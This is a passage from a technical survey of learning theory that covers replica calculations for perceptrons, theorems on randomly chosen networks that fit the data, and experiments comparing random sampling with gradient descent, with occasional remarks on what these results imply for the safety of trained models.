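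With 20 examples per weight, a Gibbs student makes errors on about 3.1 per cent of inputs and the vote on about 2.2 per cent. One perceptron can match the vote, and Buhot and colleagues explain that its weight vector is the average of all the solutions. This average is also a solution because the solution set is convex, and it is more accurate than almost all the others.

In a large network, nearly all solutions have about the same error rate. If "safe" means an error rate below some limit, the fraction of safe solutions in this model is therefore close to 0 or 1 for almost any limit. With 20 examples per weight, for instance, nearly all solutions are safe if the limit is 4 per cent, and almost none are if it is 2 per cent. This makes the typical error rate more informative than the safe fraction.

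Even here, common training methods do not pick a typical solution. Aubin and colleagues note that logistic regression, a standard way of training such classifiers, approaches the maximum-margin perceptron as the penalty on large weights goes to zero. This is the solution whose decision boundary is farthest from the nearest training example. Its error rate is about 0.5/α, or 2.5 per cent at α = 20, so a prediction based on the Gibbs learner would overestimate it by a quarter.

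### The worst student that fits the data

*Systems that can learn from examples* (Engel and Van den Broeck, 1993) uses the replica method to calculate the largest error rate of any perceptron that fits the data. The calculation restricts Gardner's volume to students with a given overlap R and finds the critical overlap at which the restricted volume vanishes. Students with a smaller overlap cannot fit a typical dataset.

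According to Urbanczik, the worst error also falls in proportion to 1/α, and only the constant differs from the typical case. The constant follows from Urbanczik's replica-symmetric formula. Just before the restricted set disappears, its remaining members are nearly identical, so *q* approaches 1. This happens when

sin²θ = (α/π)(θ − ½ sin 2θ),

where θ = πε is the angle between the student and the teacher. For small angles, the left side is about θ² and the right side about 2αθ³/(3π), so the worst error rate is about 1.5/α. This value is less certain than the Gibbs and Bayes constants, because students at a fixed overlap do not form a convex set and replica symmetry may fail.

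The table compares these results with the bound from the VC dimension. This perceptron has VC dimension *N*, so in a large network the bound becomes (2/α) log₂(2eα).

| Student or bound | Error rate for large α | At α = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal vote | 0.442/α | 2.2% |
| Maximum-margin student | 0.5/α | 2.5% |
| Gibbs student | 0.625/α | 3.1% |
| Gibbs student, annealed estimate | 1/α | 5% |
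| Worst student that fits the data | 1.5/α | 7.5% |
| VC bound | (2/α) log₂(2eα) | 68% |

The worst student makes about 2.4 times as many errors as a typical one, but the VC bound is nine times the worst student's error rate. Most of the bound's weakness in this model therefore comes from covering every possible distribution of inputs and from approximations in the proof, rather than from considering the worst solution. The bound falls below 50 per cent, the error rate of guessing, only at about 30 examples per weight.

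Another worst-case quantity is the largest gap between training error and true error among all perceptrons, including those that do not fit the data. It shrinks more slowly, as 1/√α, according to a replica calculation that Aubin and colleagues cite.

The Rademacher bound has the same slow rate. It uses the actual distribution of inputs and measures how well the class of models can fit random labels. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues show in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* that the replica method can calculate this quantity, because the smallest number of errors on random labels corresponds to the lowest energy of a spin glass. With fewer than two examples per weight, a perceptron can fit almost any random labels, so the bound is 100 per cent, even though a Gibbs student taught by a real teacher is already learning.

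Urbanczik notes that for some multilayer networks, the worst student that fits the data differs from the typical one much more than in the perceptron. Physicists often study the committee machine, a two-layer network in which *K* perceptrons receive the same input and the majority decides the output. With *n* examples and *N* inputs, the Rademacher bound stays at 100 per cent until *n*/*N* reaches about K√(ln K), and then falls as 1/√*n*. If the teacher is a committee machine of the same size, the error of a Gibbs student falls as *KN*/*n* once there is enough data.

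### The sudden jump with ±1 weights

If each of the N weights can only be +1 or −1, there are 2ᴺ possible students, and the error rate no longer falls smoothly as the number of examples grows. With few examples, a typical solution often disagrees with the teacher. At about 1.245 examples per weight, its error rate drops suddenly from about 26 per cent to zero.

The jump happens because few students are close to the teacher. Suppose there are 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples. Only 1,000 students differ from the teacher in a single weight. Each has an error rate of about 2 per cent, so its chance of fitting all the examples is about one in a billion, and probably none of them do. A student with an error rate of 25 per cent has a chance of only about 10⁻¹²⁵, but there are about 10¹⁸¹ such students, so on average about 10⁵⁶ of them fit all the examples. The solution set therefore contains the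 teacher and a vast number of students with high error rates, but almost none with low ones.

Adding examples reduces the number of poor students until none are left and the teacher is the only solution. With continuous weights the teacher is never the only solution, because some students are always close enough to it to fit the data.

The average count (the annealed average) gives a rigorous limit on when the poor students disappear. If the expected number of poor students that fit the data is far below one, most datasets have none. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues) uses this argument to prove that beyond 1.448 examples per weight, every student that fits the data is perfect, with probability approaching 1 as the network grows. The annealed average is too crude to locate the jump at 1.245, but it gives a worst-case guarantee. Exhaustive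 searches of networks with up to 32 weights agree with the replica value for the Gibbs learner.

Their proof improves on the finite-class bound, which treats every bad model as if its error rate were just above ε. They group models with the same error rate into shells and use the true survival probability for each shell. For the ±1 perceptron, the finite-class and VC bounds guarantee perfect learning only with on the order of *N*^(3/2) examples. With 10,000 weights, that is on the order of a million examples, compared with about 14,500 for the shell bound.

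The shells also show how much a learning curve can depend on the teacher. In one of Haussler and colleagues' examples, each rule outputs 1 if every input in some chosen subset is 1. If the true rule always outputs 1, each random example eliminates about half of the inputs that a student could still include. With 1,000 inputs, about ten examples are enough, whereas the VC bound is on the order of 1,000. If the true rule always outputs 0, the error falls gradually instead, even though the class of models and the distribution of inputs are the same.

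The teacher can be hard to find even when there is enough data to identify it. Lucibello and Malatesta show that between 1.245 and 1.492 examples per weight, the teacher is the global maximum in the replica formula, but the poor students remain a local maximum. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* examines this "hard phase" at α = 1.3. Conversely, algorithms sometimes find rare clusters of solutions that the typical-case calculation leaves out.

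### What mathematicians have proved

Mathematicians have since confirmed many of the replica results by other methods. In 2019, Jean Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for the Bayes-optimal error for a family of models that includes the teacher-student perceptron. The Gibbs curve follows from the same overlap. Aubin and colleagues proved the formulas for classifiers that minimise a convex loss with a penalty on large weights, which covers logistic regression. Their predictions for infinite size matched simulations in only 1,000 dimensions almost perfectly.

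In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) credit Shcherbina and Tirozzi with the first proof of Gardner's formula for the volume of weights that fit random labels. The proof covers the case where every example must be on the correct side of the decision boundary, possibly by some minimum distance. If examples may be slightly on the wrong side, the set of allowed weights is no longer convex, and mathematicians have only partial results. In 2024, mathematicians completed the proof of the 0.833 limit for ±1 weights, 35 years after Krauth and Mézard predicted it. Chen and El Alaoui's theorem extends the typical-case analysis to linear classifiers with noisy data and few examples per dimension.

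Worst-case theory has also exposed errors in replica calculations. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* proves that the Rademacher complexity of a perceptron falls as 1/√α when there are many examples. The replica-symmetric calculation gives α^(−1/3), so it must be wrong in that regime. Calculations that allow different pairs of replicas to have different overlaps give the correct rate.

The calculations need further simplifications for networks with more layers. In the committee machines above, only the first layer learns, and the number of inputs has to be much larger than the number of hidden units. Since 2024, physicists have extended the approach to networks with several trainable layers and to simplified versions of attention, which language models use to relate the words in a text to one another. The networks and simplified attention models still learn artificial tasks from a teacher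 whose architecture the physicists choose.

### What the method assumes

The calculation needs a distribution of inputs simple enough to average over. The inputs do not have to be Gaussian, because a weighted sum of many independent numbers is usually close to Gaussian. Urbanczik points out that this approximation fails for some weight vectors, such as those with only a few large weights. These vectors make up a vanishing share of the sphere, but so does the solution set, so it is hard to prove that they do not affect the result. Photographs and text are also far from independent random numbers, and their structure affects which rules a network learns.

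The calculation also requires a known teacher. The curves above assume that the student has the same architecture as the teacher and that the base measure matches the distribution the teacher was drawn from. If the labels contain errors, there may be no perfect student, and replica symmetry can fail. If the teacher is a different kind of rule, the student may be unable to copy it. Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression, which nearly matches the Bayes-optimal error with a perceptron teacher, performs very poorly when no straight boundary separates the two classes. Calculating how often a typical language model behaves safely would require a mathematical description of safe behaviour to use as the teacher, and developers do not have one.

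The formulas describe an infinitely large network with a fixed number of examples per weight. The simulations suggest that 1,000 dimensions are enough for the formulas to predict a perceptron's average error, and Buhot and colleagues found that the variation between datasets disappears as the network grows. But these results are about errors averaged over all inputs, so typical students could all have the predicted error rate and still differ on rare, dangerous inputs.

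## Theorems on randomly chosen networks that fit the data

Several recent theorems about random interpolators make weaker assumptions than replica calculations, which require a simple distribution of inputs and a teacher of a known form. Buzaglo and colleagues allow any distribution of inputs and describe the teacher by a single number, *p*, which is the probability that a network drawn from the base measure gives the same outputs as the teacher on inputs from the data distribution.

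### From the teacher's share to a bound on bad solutions

Suppose the teacher labels *n* random examples without errors. Before seeing the examples, someone lists random networks drawn from the base measure. A Gibbs learner can then return the first network on the list that fits the data. A network equivalent to the teacher always fits, so the learner never goes past the first such network on the list.

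The chance that none of the first T networks is equivalent to the teacher is (1 − p)ᵀ, which is at most e^(−pT). If T = ln(2/δ)/p, this chance is at most δ/2. Otherwise, the learner chooses from T networks that were on the list before the data arrived, so the finite-class bound applies with T in place of |H|. Allowing it a failure probability of δ/2 as well gives

ε = (ln T + ln(2/δ))/n = (ln(1/p) + ln(2/δ) + ln ln(2/δ))/n.

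The last term is very small, and Buzaglo and colleagues simplify the numerator to ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ). With (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε examples, a random interpolator has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

This probability covers both the choice of the training set and the choice of the interpolator. To get a fraction of the solution set for one training set, they use δ² in place of δ. Averaged over training sets, the share of bad interpolators (those with an error rate of at least ε) is then at most δ². The share can therefore be δ or more in at most a fraction δ of training sets, because otherwise the average would be higher. This step doubles the last term, so the requirement becomes

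n > (ln(1/p) + 6 ln(2/δ))/ε.

A PAC-Bayes bound on the average error needs about as many examples, but using it to bound the share of bad interpolators would require 1/δ times as many.

Suppose *p* is 2^(−10,000) and there are a million examples. Then ln(1/p) is 6,931, and with δ = 0.01 the other term is 32, so ε is about 0.7 per cent. This means that for 99 per cent of training sets, at least 99 per cent of the solution set has an error rate below ε.

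The share of worse networks falls very quickly above this threshold. Solving the same formula for δ shows that networks with an error rate of 1 per cent or more almost always make up less than 10⁻²²¹ of the solution set. A training algorithm would have to favour such networks by a factor of more than 10²¹⁹ to return one even once in a hundred runs. Buzaglo and colleagues do not determine when practical algorithms have such a bias.

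### Why a small teacher has a large share

A probability of 2^(−10,000) is far larger than the probability of any single setting of the weights. A student with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and one output has 101,000 weights. If each weight takes one of 32 values, including zero, with equal probability, each complete setting has probability 2^(−505,000).

Now suppose the teacher has the same form but only ten hidden neurons. The student computes the same function if ten of its neurons copy the teacher's and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes the 1,000 weights into the ten copies and all 1,000 weights into the output. The remaining 99,000 weights lead into neurons that have no effect, so they can take any value. Each of the 2,000 fixed weights has a 1 in 32 chance of being right, so *p* is at least 32^(−2,000), or 2^(−10,000).

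The table compares this bound with the finite-class bound for students of different widths. It assumes a million examples and δ = 0.01.

| Hidden neurons in the student | Weights | Maximum error of nearly all interpolators | Maximum error of every interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,100 | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 0.7% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 3.8% | no guarantee |

The typical-case bound grows much more slowly because each extra neuron adds 101 weights but fixes only one of them.

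In deeper networks, switching off a neuron requires fixing more weights. If neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each and the teacher has ten in each, the ten neurons in the upper layer that copy the teacher's must give zero weight to the other 990 neurons below them. This fixes about 10,000 weights per layer. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the number falls if each neuron also has a scale factor that multiplies its incoming signal, because setting that factor to zero switches off the whole neuron. Only 10 × 10 weights and 2,000 scale factors and biases then need to be fixed. Both versions can represent the same functions, but the teacher takes up a much larger share of the parameter space in the second.

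The theorem requires a small teacher that makes no errors, and nobody knows of one for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network has reached zero test error even on handwritten digits. They also calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test error of two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The teacher could have at most about 241,000 parameters for ResNet18, which has an error rate of about 30 per cent, and about 159,000 for ResNet50, which has an error rate of 25 per cent.

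They also prove a version for an imperfect teacher with error rate ε\*. The learner accepts any network with a training error up to ε\* + ε, and its true error is at most ε\* + 2ε with high probability. However, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the calculation with *p* = 2^(−10,000) and a million examples, the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.7 per cent to about 12 percentage points above the teacher's error rate.

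### Continuous weights

If the weights are real numbers, a random weight has zero probability of being exactly zero, so the copies counted above have no volume. Buzaglo and colleagues' result for continuous weights covers only two-layer networks and requires the examples to be at least a minimum distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. With ordinary Gaussian inputs, this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

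Even when *p* is zero, the solution set can consist almost entirely of copies of the teacher. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* proves this for networks with real-valued outputs and analytic activation functions (smooth functions such as tanh). Each exact label is an equation that the weights must satisfy. If the student has P weights and the set of teacher-equivalent settings has dimension K, then with P − K + 1 examples a random interpolator has exactly zero error, with probability 1. In the two-layer example, P is 101,000 and K is at least 99,000, so 2,001 examples are enough. This is far fewer than a million because each label is an exact real number instead of a single bit.

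Madhow and Wang extended the counting argument to deep networks with continuous weights. Their student has width W and depth D, and each weight is uniform between −M and M. The student counts as an interpolator if its outputs are within a small tolerance τ of the labels. The main assumption is that a smaller network, with width w and depth d, approximates the true function to within τ/2 on all inputs. They measure error as the probability that the student's output on a new input is off by more than τ.

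Their proof "lifts" the small network into many large ones. Suppose the large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and the small one has ten. Ten neurons in each layer of the large network carry out the small network's computation. The other 990 have strongly negative biases and get almost no input from the ten active neurons. They are ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input plus bias is negative, so the weights on their outputs have no effect and can take any value. Of the million weights between two layers, only the 10,000 that leave the active neurons have to lie in a small interval, along with 1,000 biases.

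If each interval covers a fraction 1/q of the allowed range, the lifted networks fill very roughly q^(−wWD) of the parameter space. This volume serves as *p*. A network with an error rate of at least ε fits all the data with probability at most e^(−εn), so the bad interpolators fill on average at most that fraction of the space. The lifted networks fill more of the space than the bad interpolators once εn exceeds wWD ln q.

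The intervals must be narrow enough that the small changes in the weights change the output by at most τ/2. Each of the small network's *d* layers can amplify a change, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially with *d*, in which case ln q grows in proportion to *d*. The error rate of a random interpolator is therefore at most wdWD/n, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

With *w* = 10, *d* = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. Doubling its width doubles the product but roughly quadruples the number of weights. But the omitted factors are large. For 100 inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, Madhow and Wang's formula gives a ln q of up to 83. The bound then requires at least 8.3 million/ε examples, not counting a further constant that grows with the number of inputs. The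 theorem shows how the error scales with network size but gives no useful number for a network like this.

### Wrong labels

If some training labels are wrong, an interpolator has to reproduce the mistakes. The teacher no longer fits the data, so the argument from *p* fails. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for networks whose weights and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1. It combines the teacher with a second network that memorises which labels are wrong. The combined network reverses the teacher's answer on those examples, so it fits all the training data.

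The second network can be small. If a fraction ε\* of *n* labels is wrong, specifying which ones takes about nH(ε\*) bits, where H is the binary entropy function. Harel and colleagues construct a network that identifies the wrong labels with only slightly more than nH(ε\*) weights. When one label in ten is wrong, H is 0.47, so the memorising networks fill at least about 2^(−0.47n), or 0.72ⁿ, of the parameter space. A network that disagrees with the noisy labels on more than 28 per cent of inputs fits each example with a probability below 0.72, so for large *n* such networks make up a negligible part of the solution set.

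The bound of 28 per cent holds even if the wrong labels depend on the inputs. If the errors are independent of the inputs, Harel and colleagues prove that the student typically disagrees with a share of new labels close to 2ε\*(1 − ε\*), which is 18 per cent here. This includes cases where the student is right and the new label is wrong. The student differs from the teacher's correct answers on about 10 per cent of new inputs, the same as the share of wrong labels in training. This is called tempered overfitting, because the error is higher than the optimum but well below that of guessing.

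With 100 binary inputs, the result requires the number of examples, *n*, to be well above about 66,000 and far below 2⁵⁰ so that the same input rarely appears twice. Chen and El Alaoui point out that *n* must also exceed roughly the fourth power of the number of neurons in the teacher, which is 100 million for a teacher with 100 neurons.

Madhow and Wang allow an adversary to change *m* of the labels by a limited amount after seeing the inputs. Their memorising network adds a narrow spike at each corrupted example, which makes the output match the corrupted label there and barely changes it elsewhere. The error bound becomes roughly W(wD + m)d/n, so it still tends to zero if *m* grows more slowly than *n*. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least about W times that fraction, so one wrong label in a thousand makes the bound vacuous for a network of width 1,000.

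### Linear classifiers with few examples

The theorems so far give conditions under which nearly all interpolators are good. Chen and El Alaoui study linear classifiers in *d* dimensions when the number of examples per dimension, α = n/d, is small. In one of their two data models, the classes are overlapping Gaussian clouds whose centres lie in opposite directions along a "signal" vector. In the other, the inputs form a single Gaussian cloud, and the probability of each label depends on the input's position along the signal. In both, the signal-to-noise ratio stays constant as *d* grows.

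They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of interpolators have almost the same overlap with the signal, and therefore almost the same error rate. This confirms, in these two settings, a conjecture by Theisen and colleagues that the error rates of interpolators concentrate around a single value. The typical error rate can still be high.

Chen and El Alaoui compared the theoretical typical interpolator with those found by two practical algorithms, using simulated data with 3,000 dimensions and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. They varied *n* from 30 to 3,000 and averaged the results over 20 trials with fresh data. One algorithm was gradient descent on the logistic loss. The other was an optimisation procedure that reverses the examples with negative labels, averages all the examples, and finds the classifier most closely aligned with that average among those that fit all the data.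 Both algorithms found interpolators that were much closer to the signal than the theoretical typical interpolator at every value of *n*. The theorem covers only values of α below some unspecified limit, so the comparison at larger values is valid only if the theorem's formula still holds there.

With 300 examples from the two clouds, the formula gives a typical interpolator an overlap of about 0.07 with the signal and an error rate of 47 per cent. The best possible estimate of the signal has an overlap of 0.30 and an error rate of 38 per cent. The two algorithms lie between these values. Even someone who knew the signal exactly would misclassify 16 per cent of inputs, because the clouds are not fully separated.

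The gap exists because 300 examples provide information about only 300 of the 3,000 dimensions. In the other 2,700, a random interpolator has random weights, which account for about 90 per cent of its squared length and make its predictions noisier. Gradient descent that starts from zero keeps its weights at zero in those dimensions, because each step only adds a combination of the training examples. As α increases, the examples leave fewer dimensions undetermined and the gap shrinks.

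Gradient descent therefore reliably finds solutions from an exponentially small fraction of the solution set. In this case the rare solutions are better than the typical ones, but the result shows that training can reliably find a kind of solution that occupies a tiny share of the volume. So the factor of 10²¹⁹ calculated earlier is not, by itself, evidence that training avoids bad networks.

### Why good classifiers seemed abundant

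Theisen and colleagues had concluded that good classifiers are abundant, partly because they compared typical interpolators with the worst ones, whose test accuracy was close to zero. Chen and El Alaoui compare typical interpolators with the output of gradient descent. A typical interpolator can be far better than the worst one and still worse than one found by gradient descent.

The strength of the signal also differs. Theisen and colleagues' theorem assumes that every pair of examples has the same positive correlation ρ once the sign of each negatively labelled example is flipped. The typical error rate with n examples is then (1 − ρ)/(nρ), which is 2.6 per cent for 350 examples and a correlation of 0.1.

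Chen and El Alaoui show that their two-cloud data can satisfy this assumption only if the distance between the centres grows with the dimension. In their simulation, the correlation between two examples averages about 0.0003, but individual correlations vary randomly by about 0.018 in either direction, so they are far from equal and many are negative.

Theisen and colleagues sampled the interpolators directly in their image experiments, so those results do not depend on the equal-correlation assumption. Handwritten zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, so high typical accuracy on that task is consistent with Chen and El Alaoui's theorem, in which typical performance improves as the signal gets stronger.

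### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove results in both directions for one family of models. The task is to reconstruct an unknown low-rank matrix, in which a few rows determine all the others, from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. Each model is a product of several weight matrices, like a neural network with one layer per matrix. The number of matrices is its depth, and their inner dimension is its width. The error measure covers only combinations of entries that the measurements don't determine. For random Gaussian measurements, it is roughly proportional to the expected squared error on a new measurement.

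As the width grows, a random interpolator becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the data. This happens because the product of very wide random matrices approaches a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. In such a matrix, the measured combinations carry no information about the unmeasured ones. The theorem covers linear activation functions and a broad class of antisymmetric ones, including tanh.

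Gradient descent can succeed where random sampling fails. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent almost always reconstructs the matrix closely when a two-layer linear model is wide and starts from very small random weights, and the measurements preserve the lengths of low-rank matrices. Alexander and colleagues say the two theorems together are the first proof that random sampling can be worse than gradient descent.

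Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, the product stretches one direction much more than the others, so it is close to rank one. If the unknown matrix has rank one, a random interpolator is likely to be close to it, and the probability of a large error falls in proportion to one over the depth. This theorem requires linear activations and a base measure under which the weights are rescaled so that their product always has length 1.

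Alexander and colleagues tested both effects on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. Such a matrix has nine degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements are more than enough for a learner that favours low rank. In two-layer models, random interpolators got worse as width increased, until they were no better than chance. In models of width five, they improved as depth increased. Gradient descent performed well throughout with linear and tanh activations.

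The width theorem uses a fixed tolerance for fitting the data as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a small enough tolerance at each width might still give good results. They have a theorem without this restriction, but it needs much stronger assumptions.

### What decides whether a typical solution is good

The theorems are consistent with each other because they involve different amounts of data relative to the volume of good solutions. In the two-layer example, networks equivalent to the teacher fill at least e^(−6,931) of the parameter space, and a million examples are enough to eliminate nearly all the bad ones. In 3,000 dimensions, only about e^(−2,500) of linear classifiers have an overlap of at least 0.9 with the signal. Classifiers that guess at random fit 300 examples with probability 2^(−300), or about e^(−208), so they vastly outnumber the good ones among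 those that fit the data. In the matrix problem, the number of measurements stays fixed while the width grows without limit. Buzaglo and colleagues' bound would also become vacuous in that limit, since every extra neuron increases the number of examples it requires.

The results also depend on the form of the teacher and the base measure. Depth helps in matrix factorisation because products of many random matrices tend to have low rank, as does the target. If the target had full rank, the same tendency would favour the wrong answer. For a language model, nobody knows the smallest network that would produce the intended behaviour, so nobody can calculate how many examples the theorems would require.

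All of these theorems concern accuracy on the distribution the training data comes from. In the controller example, if the dangerous input 111 never occurs in that distribution, the unsafe function C counts towards *p* just as the safe function A does. The bound would become stronger if C filled more of the parameter space. It could therefore guarantee that nearly every solution is accurate even if most of them fail on 111.

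The zero-error theorem avoids this problem only if the student matches the teacher exactly, which training on real data does not achieve. If two analytic functions are equal throughout some region of a connected space, they are equal everywhere in it, so a student that matches the teacher exactly on the training inputs also matches it on unfamiliar ones. A close match does not guarantee this. For example, the function (x/2)²⁰ is within a millionth of zero whenever *x* is between −1 and 1, but at *x* = 4 it is more than a million.

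## Experiments comparing random sampling with gradient descent

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because good solutions fill far more of the parameter space than bad ones, and gradient descent samples solutions roughly as a Gibbs learner would. To test this, researchers use methods other than gradient descent to sample networks that fit the training data, and compare them with networks trained by gradient descent.

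### Strong and weak versions

The strong version of the hypothesis is that training returns each function with the same probability as a Gibbs learner. These probabilities form the Bayesian posterior, which is the base measure restricted to the solution set and rescaled to add up to 1. The weak version is that the chance of training ending in a large region of the solution set is roughly proportional to the region's volume, but within a region training may return some solutions disproportionately often.

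The difference matters for safety. In the controller example, functions A and C both output 0 on input 110. Together they fill 75 per cent of the solution set, and training produces one of them 80 per cent of the time, which is close to their share of the volume. But C, which causes the accident, fills only a fifth of their combined volume and accounts for more than three fifths of the training runs that produce either function. The weak version can therefore hold even when the volume of safe models is a poor guide to how often training produces one.

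In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard argues informally that random sampling and gradient descent should agree to some extent. Each function has a volume and a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If one function has 10²⁰ times the volume of another, training could favour the smaller one by a factor of a million and still almost never return it. The argument assumes that differences in volume are large and that training's own biases are much weaker. The second assumption fails for the linear classifiers that Chen and El Alaoui studied, where gradient descent reliably finds solutions from an exponentially small part of the solution set.

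### Sampling very wide networks

The most direct test of the strong version compares the probabilities of individual functions. This requires many samples from the posterior, and drawing random networks until one fits thousands of images is impractical. Mingard used a shortcut that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. Each output of a very wide random network is a sum of many small random contributions, so the network's outputs on any fixed list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a Gaussian process). The architecture determines how strongly the outputs on two inputs are correlated. Standard formulas then give the distribution of outputs on the test images, given the correct outputs on the training images. Each draw from this distribution is used in place of a random network that fits the data.

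The main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as even or odd. It used 10,000 training images and 100 test images, and two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images. Mingard trained the network a million times with SGD and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

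There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the results from each method. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Only about 167,000 of the 10³⁰ labellings have three errors or fewer, so both methods strongly favoured accurate functions. Mingard found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothes and for a recurrent network on film reviews. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier reported it for networks learning a Boolean function.

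Agreement to within a factor of ten is loose for questions of safety, because function C in the controller example rises by a factor of only 3.3. About 2.3 per cent of the trained networks gave labellings that never appeared in the million random samples. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, raising the number of images per update from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. The posterior cannot explain this change, because it does not depend on the number of images per update.

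The two methods gave more similar results when Mingard increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images, and less similar results when some training labels were wrong. When a fifth of the labels were random, the average error was 13.4 per cent for trained networks and 5.8 per cent for random samples. In that experiment, 99.3 per cent of the random samples produced labellings that both methods found, compared with only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks. Mingard's explanation is that the posterior favours accurate functions less strongly when the network must also fit wrong labels, so the differences in volume are too small to outweigh the other influences on training.

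The Gaussian process also differs from a Gibbs learner in what counts as a fit. The main version labels the two classes +1 and −1 and requires outputs close to those values. For a Gibbs learner, a network also fits if its outputs have the right sign but are close to zero. Mingard also ran a version that requires only the right sign. The correlation was still strong, but weaker than in the main version, perhaps because this version needs a further approximation.

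### Guess and check

Guess and check avoids these approximations by drawing random weights until a network of ordinary size fits the training data. The expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of training images. If each guess labels two-class images at random, the chance of fitting 32 of them is one in 4.3 billion, and each further image halves that chance.

In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this method to propose the volume hypothesis under that name. They drew the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had more than 10,000 weights and had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images, given 2 to 32 training examples. Some weight settings fitted the training images but got 10,000 test images wrong, so the architecture did not rule out bad solutions. Yet the random networks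 were about as accurate as SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss.

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does much better without the last condition, because most networks found by guess and check have higher losses. The comparison also depends on how one measures loss. Once a network's answers are right, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a number greater than one makes it more confident and lowers its loss without changing its answers. They therefore divided the outputs by the size of the weights before calculating the loss.

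In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced part of the agreement between SGD and guess and check to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. They generated 2,000 LeNets with each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment, its average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent, against 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which adjusts the scale of the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess and check did not improve, because the scale of a layer's weights does not affect the network's classifications.

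The large starting weights hindered SGD because they produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero and the gradients are tiny once every training image is classified correctly. Training then almost stops, even if the decision boundary is very close to some of the images. Properly initialized networks continued to move the boundary away from the training images, and their losses were much lower than those of random networks, with little overlap between the two groups.

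To compare SGD with random sampling at similar losses, Peleg and Hein stopped training some properly initialized networks after one pass through the data. These networks were still more accurate than random networks with the same loss. They also ran SGD on networks found by guess and check, which fitted the training data perfectly. This further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. So in these experiments, SGD did not pick solutions in proportion to their volume, even among solutions with similar losses.

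Peleg and Hein tested how width affects the two methods, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network (ResNet) on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR10. As the networks got wider, SGD became more accurate, while guess and check stayed about the same. The chance that a random network fitted the data did not change either. Chiang and colleagues had reported that random networks improve with width, but they compared networks of different widths at equal normalised loss. Peleg and Hein reversed that result by normalising the loss differently, so they relied on test accuracy instead.

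Extra depth made guess and check less accurate, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Alexander and colleagues proved the opposite for random interpolators in matrix factorisation, where depth helped because the target had low rank. Deep networks often do well with more data than guess and check can handle, so Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

### Counting networks with a random walk

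Physicists had already dealt with a similar problem, counting extremely rare states of a material. The Wang–Landau algorithm, published in 2001, estimates the number of states at each energy, called the density of states. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) applies it to networks by treating the training error as the energy. If the algorithm also records test accuracy, it can estimate what fraction of the solution set has high test accuracy.

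The algorithm starts with the same estimated number of networks for every combination of training and test accuracy. It takes a random walk through the parameter space. At each step, it proposes changing a few weights and compares the estimates for the old and new combinations. If the new combination has the lower estimate, the walk always moves there. If its estimate is 1,000 times higher, the walk moves there with probability 1/1,000. After every step, the algorithm raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return to it.

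Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm makes these corrections smaller and repeats the process until they are negligible. The final estimates are proportional to the number of networks with each combination, or to their volume if the weights are continuous. Among networks with no training errors, the test accuracy with the highest estimate is the one a Gibbs learner would most often achieve. The walk can reach these networks even if random guessing would never find them.

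### A high-entropy advantage

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two versions of this algorithm to compare typical and trained networks in the same loss band. The base measure is uniform over weights within a fixed range, which is narrower for wider networks. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of volume, so the typical networks in a loss band are those with the highest entropy. The table compares typical and trained networks at low training loss.

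| Task | Training examples | Parameters | Typical networks compared with trained ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating two spirals of points | 40 | 116 (smallest network) | Much more accurate |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | 76% accurate, against 68% |
| Photographs of deer and frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | More accurate |
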